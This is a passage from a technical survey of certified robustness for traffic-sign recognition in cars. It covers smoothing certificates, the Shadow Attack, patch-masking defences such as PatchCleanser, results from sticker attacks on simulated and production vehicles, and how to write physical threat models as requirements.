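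Suppose a classifier ignores its input and outputs one particular label with probability 0.75. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify that label for every picture at a radius of 0.34. If the label were "stop sign", then speed limit signs, trees and empty roads would all be certified as stop signs. Research papers report certified accuracy, which excludes these errors because researchers have the correct labels and count only correct answers, but a car on the road has no correct labels to check against.

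Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal from a certification method is the absence of a certificate. That is somewhat too pessimistic for ordinary driving, where a large radius can be weak evidence that a robustly trained model is right, but an attacker can deliberately produce inputs that have a large radius and a wrong prediction.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which makes a model give a wrong label and certify it. The attack edits stored pictures and casts no real shadow. It penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall shifts in colour, and unequal changes to red, green and blue, but it doesn't limit the L2 or L-infinity size of the change. The result is usually a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas. The attack searches for a picture whose noisy copies nearly all receive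 the same wrong label, so that smoothing will certify that label.

The main version of the attack found a successful change for every picture on which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. A stricter version, which made the pattern pure grey, succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table compares the average certified radii.

| Pictures | Noise σ | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
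| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images received larger radii on average. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10, but not for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. At those levels, a small radius would be a weak sign of tampering. The attack may have been at a disadvantage on ImageNet because the researchers, to save time, tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels.

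Ghiasi and colleagues emphasise that all these certificates are technically correct. No small change to the attacked picture will alter the wrong answer. The attack made a larger change to the original picture than the certificate covers. Smooth changes in brightness are closer to what an attacker on the road can produce than separate changes to every pixel, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone could cast such a pattern onto a sign.

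Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker, because each one marks a region where searching for a different answer is pointless. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This offers little protection against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can calculate the certificates.

### From one norm to another

A proof in one norm gives a much weaker guarantee in another. Cullen and colleagues show that an L2 certificate of radius r, for a picture with d values, guarantees an L-infinity radius of r/√d. For the crop, an L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees only 0.8 grey levels in L-infinity, a tenth of the customary budget of eight.

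In the other direction, an L-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.03, about one thirty-seventh of the smoothing radius, because an L2 attacker can put the whole change into a single value. Neither certificate is stronger in general, because each ball contains changes that the other excludes.

The large sticker's perturbation is about 24 times the L2 radius and 16 times the L-infinity radius. Converting between norms matters to someone who can edit pixels and choose which norm to exploit, but it doesn't help describe what someone can do with tape.

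### Traffic signs and current certified accuracy

The three traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition use weights of +1 or −1, though two of them also contain a few ordinary values. Such networks need little memory and energy, which makes them attractive for cars. The networks' inputs are between 30 and 64 pixels square. The benchmark's designers chose three German test pictures for each network and set L-infinity budgets of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 for each picture. Ladner and colleagues don't state the scale, but the budgets are almost certainly in grey levels, since a budget of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would allow every possible picture.

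This gave 45 problems, and each program had up to eight minutes per problem. No program proved, for any problem, that the network's answer stayed the same throughout the perturbation budget. The most successful program found a change of answer within the budget in 36 problems and left the other nine undecided. The next best found changes in 22 problems, and a third program found a change in one.

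Even a better program could not produce a certificate for those 36 problems, because the property is false. Network size alone doesn't explain the result, because in the same competition the best program proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, about 78 times as many as the largest sign network has. The larger network's inputs had 150,528 values, as many as the road-sign crop, though some of the properties allowed changes to only one pixel. The sign result is weak evidence about sign recognition in general, because nine pictures are a tiny sample and the designers report no training for robustness.

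Models trained specifically for certification do much better. Kaulen contributed six to the competition and described them as state of the art. The table gives their results on the full sets of 10,000 test pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that a model labels correctly and for which a program proved that no change within the L-infinity budget alters the label.

| Pictures and budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
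|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Because some cases are undecided, a model's true robust accuracy could be higher than its certified accuracy. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has the lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard one, so a faster program might reverse their ranking. The undecided cases for all six models would have taken a single computer about 35 days in total, without producing an answer.

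At 8/255, the best of these models mislabels more than 42% of ordinary pictures. An attacker using Gilmer and colleagues' test-set attack would have a better than even chance of finding an error within two tries. The 2021 RobustBench leader, which had no robustness proof, mislabelled fewer than 8%. Choosing the certified model for a car would mean accepting many more everyday errors in exchange for protection against changes that nobody can make at the roadside.

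### The case for a proof

Mangal and colleagues reply that certificates, unlike testing, end the cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others break it with a stronger attack. If the proof is valid, no future attack inside the certified ball can change the model's answer.

A certificate has an advantage over testing against known attacks even when its threat model is unrealistic. If a model withstands today's attacks, an engineer can't tell whether it is robust within the norm ball or the attacks were weak. A certificate proves robustness within the ball, which makes comparisons between models meaningful.

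The low accuracies may not be permanent either. Mangal and colleagues cite a result that if inputs with different labels are far enough apart, some function is perfectly accurate, robust at the chosen radius and easy to certify with a Lipschitz check. They concede that the result doesn't explain how to train a network to behave like this function, and that such a network would need extra capacity. In 2023, they reported that the best certified accuracies from methods that give certainty had risen by more than half within a few years on datasets such as CIFAR-10. But they measured this progress at an L2 radius of 36/255, which allows an average change of less than a tenth of a grey level per value on the road-sign crop.

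The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produces it. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded errors from eight of the thirteen programs, which gave wrong answers, gave invalid counterexamples, or left counterexamples out. A faulty counterexample is less serious than a false proof, and one program produced most of the faulty counterexamples because of a late bug. Still, the organisers want future programs to publish proofs that others can check, so that users don't have to trust the program.

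Cullen and colleagues respond to the argument that even partial protection improves security by saying that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences, which would leave them less safe. This is plausible, but they offer no study of how users respond to certificates. Clear labels would reduce the risk. A certificate for the road-sign crop could state its size as "one altered pixel" or "a sticker 3 mm wide", so a buyer would know that tests with tape, paint and shadows were still necessary.

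## From a misread image to a driving error

Suppose someone proved that a model reads 99% of camera frames correctly, whatever an attacker at the roadside does. Unlike a certificate for an ε-ball, this proof would cover the changes such an attacker can make, but we couldn't work out from it how often the car makes a mistake. Assume that in each of the 256 frames of a car's approach to a junction, the model has a 1% chance of reporting a stop sign that isn't there, independently of the other frames. A car that brakes after a single false report would brake wrongly on about 92% of approaches. A car that waits for four false reports in a row would brake wrongly on about three approaches in a million.

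The model is equally accurate in both cars, so the difference comes entirely from the software that uses its outputs. An attack succeeds at the system level only if it changes what the vehicle reports or does.

### Between the model's answer and the brakes

A car's software first has to find the sign in the full frame. Unless the detector also classifies the sign, the software then crops the region around it for a separate classifier. The crop shifts slightly from frame to frame, so an error that depends on the exact crop tends to disappear quickly. An error caused by the sign's overall colour or shape can survive many crops.

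Tracking software then links detections across frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes trackers by how many frames in a row must show an object before the tracker accepts it, and how many in a row must miss it before the tracker drops it. Baidu's driving system, Apollo, accepts an object after four frames and drops it after six missed frames, or 0.3 seconds at 20 frames a second. A tracker from a research paper drops an object only after 40 missed frames, or two seconds. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, the sign will be missed in all of the next six frames 53% of the time, but in all of the next 40 only 1.5% of the time.

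Some cars also keep a sign's reading in memory after the sign leaves the camera's view, so a correct or false reading can persist. A map could supply a sign that the camera missed or cast doubt on one that shouldn't be there. But a car that ignored every unmapped sign would also ignore temporary signs at roadworks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source besides the camera.

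Finally, the planner decides whether to brake. A car braking hard from 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop. An attack that hides a stop sign only within those 20 metres comes too late, because the car should already be braking.

### Stop signs in a driving simulator

In 2023, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres along a normal driving line, and measured how often four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then entered these rates into a simulated car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controls, and ran each of five combinations of attack and detector ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

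The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and in 71.2% for the most successful combination. The car never crossed the stop line. The attacks worked mainly at long range, and by the time the car had to brake, the tracker had always picked up the sign.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It averages nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector, an old model called YOLO v2, never found the unaltered sign either. Scored the same way, an unaltered sign would have an "attack success rate" of about 66%.

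The researchers then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which the car decides whether to stop. The table shows the results for three detectors on which the original attacks had caused no violations.

| Detector | Frames with sign hidden, original attack | Frames with sign hidden, redesigned attack | Runs that crossed the stop line, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
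| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

Increasing the share of hidden frames by about 20 percentage points raised the violation rate by about 70 points on average. The 10% result also required adjusting the pattern further.

The original attacks caused no violations partly because of the car's settings. When the simulated car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared instead of 6, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with another driving system's settings. At the gentler rate, the car has to start braking about 36 metres from the line, where the attack hid the sign in every frame. The simulation also dropped detections at random, but real misses probably cluster, which would make six in a row more likely.

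The result also did not extend to pedestrians. An existing attack, a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from detectors, caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without redesign.

### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues moved from simulation to real cars. They tested four of five models but did not reveal which four. The five were the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

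The researchers reproduced three published hiding attacks, including a version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers designed for detectors. They designed each pattern on two publicly available models and hoped it would also fool the cars, whose software they couldn't inspect. They drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

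Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both stop and speed-limit signs. Its speed-limit function resisted every attack. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks used on models they weren't designed for. One of the two successful attacks had a reported rate of only 18.9%, so the published rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work on a real car.

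Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. An attack that succeeds 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands.

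The low speed also gave the cars far more time to recognise the sign than they would have on a road. Covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than five at 25 mph. And the tests recorded only what the cars displayed, not how they would drive.

### What the car remembers

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to each parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. In every trial, three of the four cars kept the sign in memory and dropped it only after passing the place where it had stood. The researchers call this spatial memorization. A tracker, by contrast, usually drops an object within three seconds.

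This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to make a false one appear. An attack that hides a sign must keep working until the car has passed it, because the car can store the sign after one successful detection. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once, for long enough that the car stores the sign.

The researchers express this by dividing the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the attack's success rate in stretch i is fᵢ, then

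hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%. The single-image rate of 50% therefore overstates the success of hiding and understates that of appearing, each by 46.9 percentage points. The error is largest, at about 53 points, when the single-image rate is about 67% for hiding or 33% for appearing.

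The next table applies the formula to hiding attacks whose designers had full access to the detector. The success rates come from printed signs filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers, 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Attack of 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Attack of 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The 2019 work also included an attack that makes a stop sign appear. Frame by frame, it succeeded about a third as often as the hiding attack. When the formula accounts for memory, the appearing attack's estimated success rate is 87.6%, nearly twice that of the hiding attack. On models the attacks weren't designed for, the estimates are 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

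These estimates treat the stretches as independent. If an attack that works in one stretch usually works in the others too, hiding is easier than the formula predicts and appearing is harder. The researchers also didn't test appearing attacks on the four cars. The success of the DiffSign posters on two production cars is consistent with appearing attacks being easier, but that experiment didn't isolate the effect of memory.

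Memory doesn't fully explain the rooftop results either. The only car without spatial memorization resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that was fooled had it, so differences between the cars' detectors must also matter.

Attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another are a separate case. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues explain that the effect of such an attack depends on how the car's memory handles conflicting readings. If the car keeps its first reading of a speed limit, the attack must work from far away, but if later readings replace earlier ones, it must work close to the sign.

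The same defence can therefore be very effective against one attack and weak against another. Suppose it reduces an attack's success to 10% in each of five independent stretches. A hiding attack would then succeed once in 100,000 approaches, but an appearing attack would still succeed in 41% of them. Robust accuracy on single images doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

### Proofs about the whole system

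Mangal and colleagues argue that robust perception can nevertheless make a whole system provably safer. They cite work by Calinescu and colleagues from 2022 and a later study, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, which found that more accurate perception can lead to stronger formal safety guarantees. They combine this with the link Calinescu and colleagues had observed between stable answers and accuracy in robustly trained models. A system that acted only on stable answers should make fewer dangerous errors.

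Păsăreanu and colleagues studied an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network uses a camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a controller steers accordingly. Proving anything about how the network behaves on every possible image would be extremely difficult, so the researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities measured on 11,108 images. When the plane pointed straight ahead, for example, the network recognised this 67.5% of the time. A program combined the table with simple models of the controller and the plane to calculate the probability that the plane would leave the taxiway or turn too far.

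The controller can often correct an error before it does harm. In this model, a plane that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, needs two wrong readings to reach an unsafe state. Multiplying the published probabilities gives about a 1% chance that it turns too far within two steps.

That calculation assumes that errors in the readings are independent and occur with the probabilities in the table. An attacker who made the network output the same wrong heading twice, while it still placed the plane on the centre line, would cause the excessive turn every time. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the images come from a fixed distribution that the test data represent, so their result covers ordinary errors but not attacks.

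They also added a check that rejected images the network was likely to get wrong. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and accuracy on these was 76% instead of 70% for heading and 66% instead of 62% for position. The calculated probability of an unsafe state fell, which supports the link between accuracy and safety. But the check looked for patterns of activity inside the network that were associated with errors, and didn't test robustness within a norm ball. The researchers suggest that such a test could serve the same purpose in other systems.

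When the check rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after too many rejections in a row. Retaking the image works well against passing glare, but a sticker stays on the sign, so the next image may fail the same check. An attacker could therefore use a sticker to make a car stop.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate table of error probabilities for each environmental condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) derives its model of perception from sample runs, then tests whether the guarantees hold in a new setting. An engineer could treat a sticker on a sign as another condition and measure the error rates from footage of real signs with stickers on them. The guarantee would cover the stickers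 in the footage, but an attacker could choose one that causes more errors.

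## Threat models stated as sets of physical changes

Tests on filmed stickers cannot guarantee that a model will handle stickers nobody filmed. An engineer can make a broader claim by describing all the stickers of interest with a few measurable quantities. For a rectangular sticker, these are its position on the sign, width, height and printed pattern. Limits on these quantities define a physical parameter set, and the model must read the sign correctly with any one sticker from the set applied.

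Let θ now stand for the list of quantities that describe the change to the scene (in earlier formulas it stood for the model's parameters), and Θ for all the values that the threat model permits. V is again the set of views, and C(θ, v) is the picture that the camera takes of the altered scene from view v. The strictest requirement on a model F is

F(C(θ, v)) = y for every θ in Θ and every v in V

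where y is the correct label. No system could meet this if V included a view in which a lorry hides the sign. A more workable version sets a pass level q:

for every θ in Θ, F(C(θ, v)) = y in at least a share q of the views in V

The attacker picks the worst θ but has to keep it for the whole approach.

Norms can still be used here, as limits on θ. If a sign may turn by up to 15 degrees and shift by up to 5 centimetres, dividing each change by its limit and requiring that neither result exceeds 1 gives an L-infinity budget. If the attacker has a fixed amount of tape to divide among several strips, the limit on total area is an L1 budget, and a limit on the number of strips is an L0 budget. These budgets are as easy to write down as a pixel budget, but their limits are in physical units such as degrees and square centimetres, so anyone can compare them with what people do to signs.

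The ranges must also exclude changes that alter the correct answer. For example, a sticker that covers a whole digit makes a speed limit unreadable for people too. Engineers can check this by asking people to read signs altered as far as Θ allows.

### Training against the worst rectangle

Wu and colleagues found that norm-based training was weak against stickers, so they replaced the ε-ball with a rectangle of fixed size. The simulated attacker can place the rectangle anywhere in the image and fill it with an adversarial pattern. In the face experiments, the pattern could change each pixel value by up to half the pixel range, so the threat model still includes a pixel norm, but only as a loose limit on the sticker's colours. Wu and colleagues chose a rectangle because eyeglass frames and stickers both cover part of an object, and an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep that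 part small.

Searching for the worst position and the worst pattern together is slow. A 70-pixel square fits into a 224-pixel picture in 24,025 positions, so spending 30 steps on the pattern at each one would take about 720,000 steps for a single training picture. Wu and colleagues split the search in two:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over every position and keep the one that raises the loss most.
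2. Leave the rectangle there and improve its pattern by projected gradient descent.

A faster version uses the loss gradient to shortlist 30 positions for faces, or 10 for signs, and tries the grey rectangle only at those positions. Both versions can underestimate the attacker, because a patterned rectangle may do the most damage in a different place from a grey one.

For traffic signs, the best rectangle was a square covering about 5% of the picture. Models trained on it labelled over 90% of the 40 stop signs correctly under the simulated sticker attack, or about 85% with the faster search, compared with 42.5% for the best norm-trained model and 62.5% for the best smoothed one. The rectangle-trained models recognised every unaltered stop sign, but their accuracy across all sign types was about 95%, compared with 98.69% for the undefended model. Rectangle training also worked better than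 both norm-based defences against the eyeglass frames.

This is good evidence for choosing the training set based on what attackers can do, because the training set included neither the frames nor the stop-sign stickers. But frames, stickers and rectangles all put a pattern over a small part of the picture, so the result provides little evidence about shadows. All the tests were also digital.

### Proof by covering every position

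A search for the worst sticker can miss it. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, prove robustness to every square patch up to an assumed size, whatever its pattern and position. Their defence covers parts of the picture with blank masks, arranged so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks are s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

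p + s − 1

pixels wide. A patch covering 2% of a 224-pixel picture is about 32 pixels wide. The usual grid of 6 by 6 masks then has a spacing of 33 pixels, which makes each mask 64 pixels wide.

One of the 36 masked pictures is free of the patch, but the defence doesn't know which. It finds out by masking twice:

1. Classify the picture under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
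2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every second mask in turn.
3. If the answer stays the same under all the second masks, return it.
4. If no minority answer passes this check, return the majority answer.

If the model labels a clean picture of a stop sign "stop" under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all, no permitted patch can make the defence return anything else. One first-round mask hides the patch and leaves the same picture as it would on the clean sign, so the model answers "stop" at least once and a wrong answer can't be unanimous. A wrong minority answer fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back "stop". If "stop" is itself in the minority, it passes the second round. The mask that hides the patch is already in place and adding another doesn't change the answer, so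 the defence never falls back on the wrong majority.

If a stop sign 76 cm wide fills the crop, a 32-pixel patch corresponds to a sticker 11 cm wide. The smoothing certificate for the same crop covered about 3 mm. If the software always crops tightly around the sign, the sticker fills the same share of the picture as the car approaches, so one limit in centimetres works at every distance. But the limit needs a margin, because a sticker turned by 45 degrees has to be under 8 cm wide to fit the assumed square, and lens blur spreads its edges into neighbouring pixels.

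On ImageNet, the best version labelled 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly, about one percentage point less than the undefended model, and had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the picture. It took 672 milliseconds per picture, during which a car at 20 mph travels 6 metres. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

The assumed shape of a patch matters as much as its size. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% against any rectangle up to that area. It was 45.8% against two 1% squares and 63.2% against one 2% square. The stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues attacked had several stickers each, so a certificate against a single square wouldn't cover them.

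### Traffic signs under masks

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to German traffic signs, where it nearly failed. With normally trained classifiers and a 2.4% patch, certified accuracy was between 1.7% and 4.8%. The smaller of the two classifiers misclassified 50% to 59% of signs when one mask covered the centre, and the defence certified none of its 651 speed-limit pictures.

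The 30 and 80 signs from the earlier example help explain this. They differ by roughly two small black bars. Each bar fits under some mask in the grid, so one pair of masks hides the whole difference between the signs. If two photographs of the signs were otherwise identical, the classifier would receive the same masked picture for both and give them the same label. Double masking could then certify at most one of them. This is true even if the bars are too far apart for a single 32-pixel patch to turn one sign into the other, because two masks can hide areas that one patch can't cover.

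Saxena and colleagues retrained the classifiers on pictures with two masks each, often placed over the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for the large one, while accuracy on unaltered signs fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. They don't report how many speed-limit signs the retrained models could certify. A model that identifies a speed limit with the digits hidden may be using the background or another incidental clue that might not work on another road. The study also used only 2,000 test pictures, one training run per model and digitally made patches.

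### Certifying a picture that may already carry a patch

Double masking certifies a clean picture whose correct label is known. A car has neither the label nor any assurance that the picture is clean. The obvious adaptation is to replace the correct label with the model's own answer. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can't certify a patched version of a certified picture if the patch has changed the model's answer. The check requires that changed answer under every pair of masks, but any pair that hides the patch restores the original answer.

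MRCert applies up to four masks and uses different checks for images that appear clean and images that appear patched. For 38.7% of ImageNet images, it can guarantee the correct label and a certificate for both the clean image and every version with a 16-pixel patch. For 32-pixel patches, the share falls to 15.6%. The proof assumes that each image has at most one patch of the stated size and that the model would have labelled the clean image correctly, so an image that the model mislabels without any patch can still receive a certificate.

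*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure for clean pictures, 75.5% for a 2% patch with a single round of masking. Its masks hide every possible patch position k times, and when the answers disagree, the defence looks for a label that appears exactly k times. The theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote returns the correct label. The attacker can still influence the answers under all the masks that miss the patch, and might make a wrong label appear exactly k times, so the 75.5% shouldn't count as certified accuracy in the same sense as the other results.

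The table also includes *PatchCURE* (2023), a later defence that can use the same double masking. The patches cover about 2% of each ImageNet picture and 2.4% of each sign picture.

| Defence | Reported by | Pictures | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | Xiang and colleagues | ImageNet | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 81.4% | 53.4% |
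| MRCert | Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | Lyu and colleagues | ImageNet | 84.5% | 75.5% (proof incomplete) |
| PatchCleanser with mask-aware training | Saxena and colleagues | German signs | 93.7% | 60.0% |

Other defences guarantee only a warning that a patch is present. This guarantee is easier to prove, but *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out that these defences often have to use a fallback.

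*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends masking to robots that act on what their cameras see. The system certifies a whole run only if every decision passes the masking check, and the patch may move within the picture between decisions. The certificate shows that each action stays close to one the robot would have chosen with the patch hidden. It guarantees that the task succeeds only under a further assumption about how the robot behaves with masked pictures. The size limit applies to the patch's area in the picture, which grows as the camera approaches. A limit in centimetres therefore also requires a minimum distance, unless the software crops and rescales the object.

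### Rotation, lighting and camera motion

No mask can hide a rotation or a change in brightness, because these affect the whole picture, but each has only one parameter. As a sign turns from −15 to 15 degrees, its picture follows a curve through the space of possible pictures. A row of overlapping ε-balls can cover this curve. If the model gives the correct label at the centre of each ball and is certified to keep that label throughout the ball, it is correct at every angle in the range. The proof uses the pixel norm, but the threat model is defined by the range of angles.

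The computing time depends on how far the picture moves along the curve. In the 224-pixel crop, a one-pixel shift produced an L2 change of 33.9. Rotating the crop by one degree moves its outer parts by about two pixels. If every edge moved that far, which overstates the change, a 30-degree rotation would trace a path about 2,000 long in L2 distance. A smoothing certificate with a radius of 1.16 covers 2.3 of that length, so the whole path needs about 860 certificates. At Cohen and colleagues' 110 seconds per certificate, one picture takes 26 hours.

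Brightness shifts of up to 0.25 in either direction would need another 84 certificates. Covering every combination of rotation and brightness takes far more computation, because each ball has to cover both changes. A simple grid requires about 290,000 certificates, or a year of computing. Adding parameters multiplies the computation again.

For brightness, smoothing the parameter itself takes much less computation. The certifier adds the same random number, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.11, to every pixel value instead of adding separate noise to each. If the model returns the same label at least 99% of the time, the earlier formula gives a radius of 0.11 × 2.33, or 0.256, in brightness, so one certificate covers the full range.

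This works because two brightness shifts add up exactly, as long as no value reaches pure black or white. Rotations of a digital picture don't quite add up, because each one blends neighbouring pixels. Turning a picture by 5 degrees and then by 3 differs slightly from turning it by 8, and a proof has to bound the difference. Bound propagation can calculate the range of each pixel value over a small range of angles, but if it then treats the pixels as independent, it includes many pictures that no single angle could produce. Using smaller ranges of angles reduces the number of these impossible pictures but requires more calculations.

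Camera motion has six parameters, three for position and three for orientation, so a grid with only ten values for each has a million points. As the camera moves, the outline of a flat sign changes according to an exact geometric rule. No such simple rule describes the background, because near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden objects come into view. A proof about the full frame therefore needs a three-dimensional model of the scene, but a proof about a tight crop of the sign mostly doesn't.

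All these proofs apply to computed images. If the real image differs from the computed one by up to e in L2, each certificate needs a margin of e to cover the real image. Sensor noise alone can exceed the smoothing radius.

### Changes that nobody listed

A certificate against stickers 11 cm wide does not cover a sticker 15 cm wide, or a shadow over a third of the sign. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating the patch's size or shape undermines their defence. A list of families of physical changes is also never complete. One based on the stop-sign stickers of 2017 would have left out triangular shadows, infrared light and posters that software, but not people, classifies as signs.

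The limits in a physical threat model can be as arbitrary as the ε-ball in current practice, since researchers who certify patches of 1%, 2% and 3% of the image mostly chose these sizes because earlier papers used them. But researchers can correct a size limit by measuring the stickers on real signs, whereas no survey of roads would reveal the right value of ε.

Testing on families that the designers didn't use gives some idea of how the model handles changes outside the list. Malware detectors that learned to resist EvadeML but then mostly caught nothing from MalGAN show why this is necessary. The test families should differ in kind from those used in training. For a model trained on rectangles, a shadow is a harder and more informative test than an oval sticker. Once designers start tuning the model to improve its score on shadows, they need a new test family.

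To spot-check the simulation against a real camera, testers can print and film the most damaging stickers it found, along with a random selection from Θ. The damaging stickers show whether the attack survives printing and weather, and the random ones show how well the simulation predicts the camera's pictures. If a model reads 95% of the simulated random stickers correctly but only 80% of the filmed ones, its simulated score against the worst sticker is probably also too high.

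The developer can at least state the residual risk. The statement should list the physical changes the threat model leaves out, explain why it leaves them out, and name whatever else protects the car from them, such as a map that shows the junction.

### One requirement rewritten

A requirement based on a pixel-norm budget might read: "The classifier shall label every test image correctly and give the same label to every image within an L-infinity distance of 8/255 from it." A requirement for stickers on stop signs needs more parts.

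| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Change | One opaque sticker with any printed pattern, anywhere on the face of a stop sign |
| Range | Area up to A cm², no side longer than L cm |
| Viewing conditions | Approaches at up to s km/h, starting D metres away, up to α degrees to the side, by day and by night, in rain up to r mm an hour |
| Outcome measured | The vehicle registers the stop sign at least d metres before the line |
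| Pass level | For each of the k most damaging stickers found by a stated search, no failures in n approaches |
| Not covered | Several stickers, shadows, projected or infrared light, and signs that someone has covered or removed |

The letters stand for values that depend on the vehicle and on where it drives. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety in road vehicles. Both documents are too general to supply the values for a particular car, so citing either one doesn't replace stating the set of physical changes.

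The distance d follows from the speed v, the braking rate a and the time t that the software needs to accept a sign:

d = v²/(2a) + v·t

The simulated car that braked at 3.4 metres per second squared from 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop. If its tracker needs four frames at 20 frames a second, the car travels another 3 metres before it brakes. A sticker that hides the sign until the car is 30 metres away would therefore cause a failure, even if the model detected the sign correctly in every later frame.

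The number of approaches for each sticker, n, depends on how low a failure rate the developer wants to claim. If conditions are drawn at random from the stated ranges, 100 approaches without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3%. Claiming a rate of at most 1% takes 299 approaches without a failure.
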